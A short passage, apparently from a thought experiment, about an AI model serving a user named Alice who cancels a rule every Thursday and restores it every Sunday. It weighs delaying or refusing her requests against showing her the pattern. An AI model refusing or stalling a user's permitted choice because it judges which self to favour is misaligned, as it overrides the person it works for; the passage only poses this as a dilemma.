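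Alice might still cancel the rule every Thursday evening and restore it every Sunday morning. A longer wait would favour her Sunday decision, and refusing to restore the rule would favour her Thursday one. The assistant could show her the pattern and ask what she wants to do about it, but it would still have to choose which day to ask.
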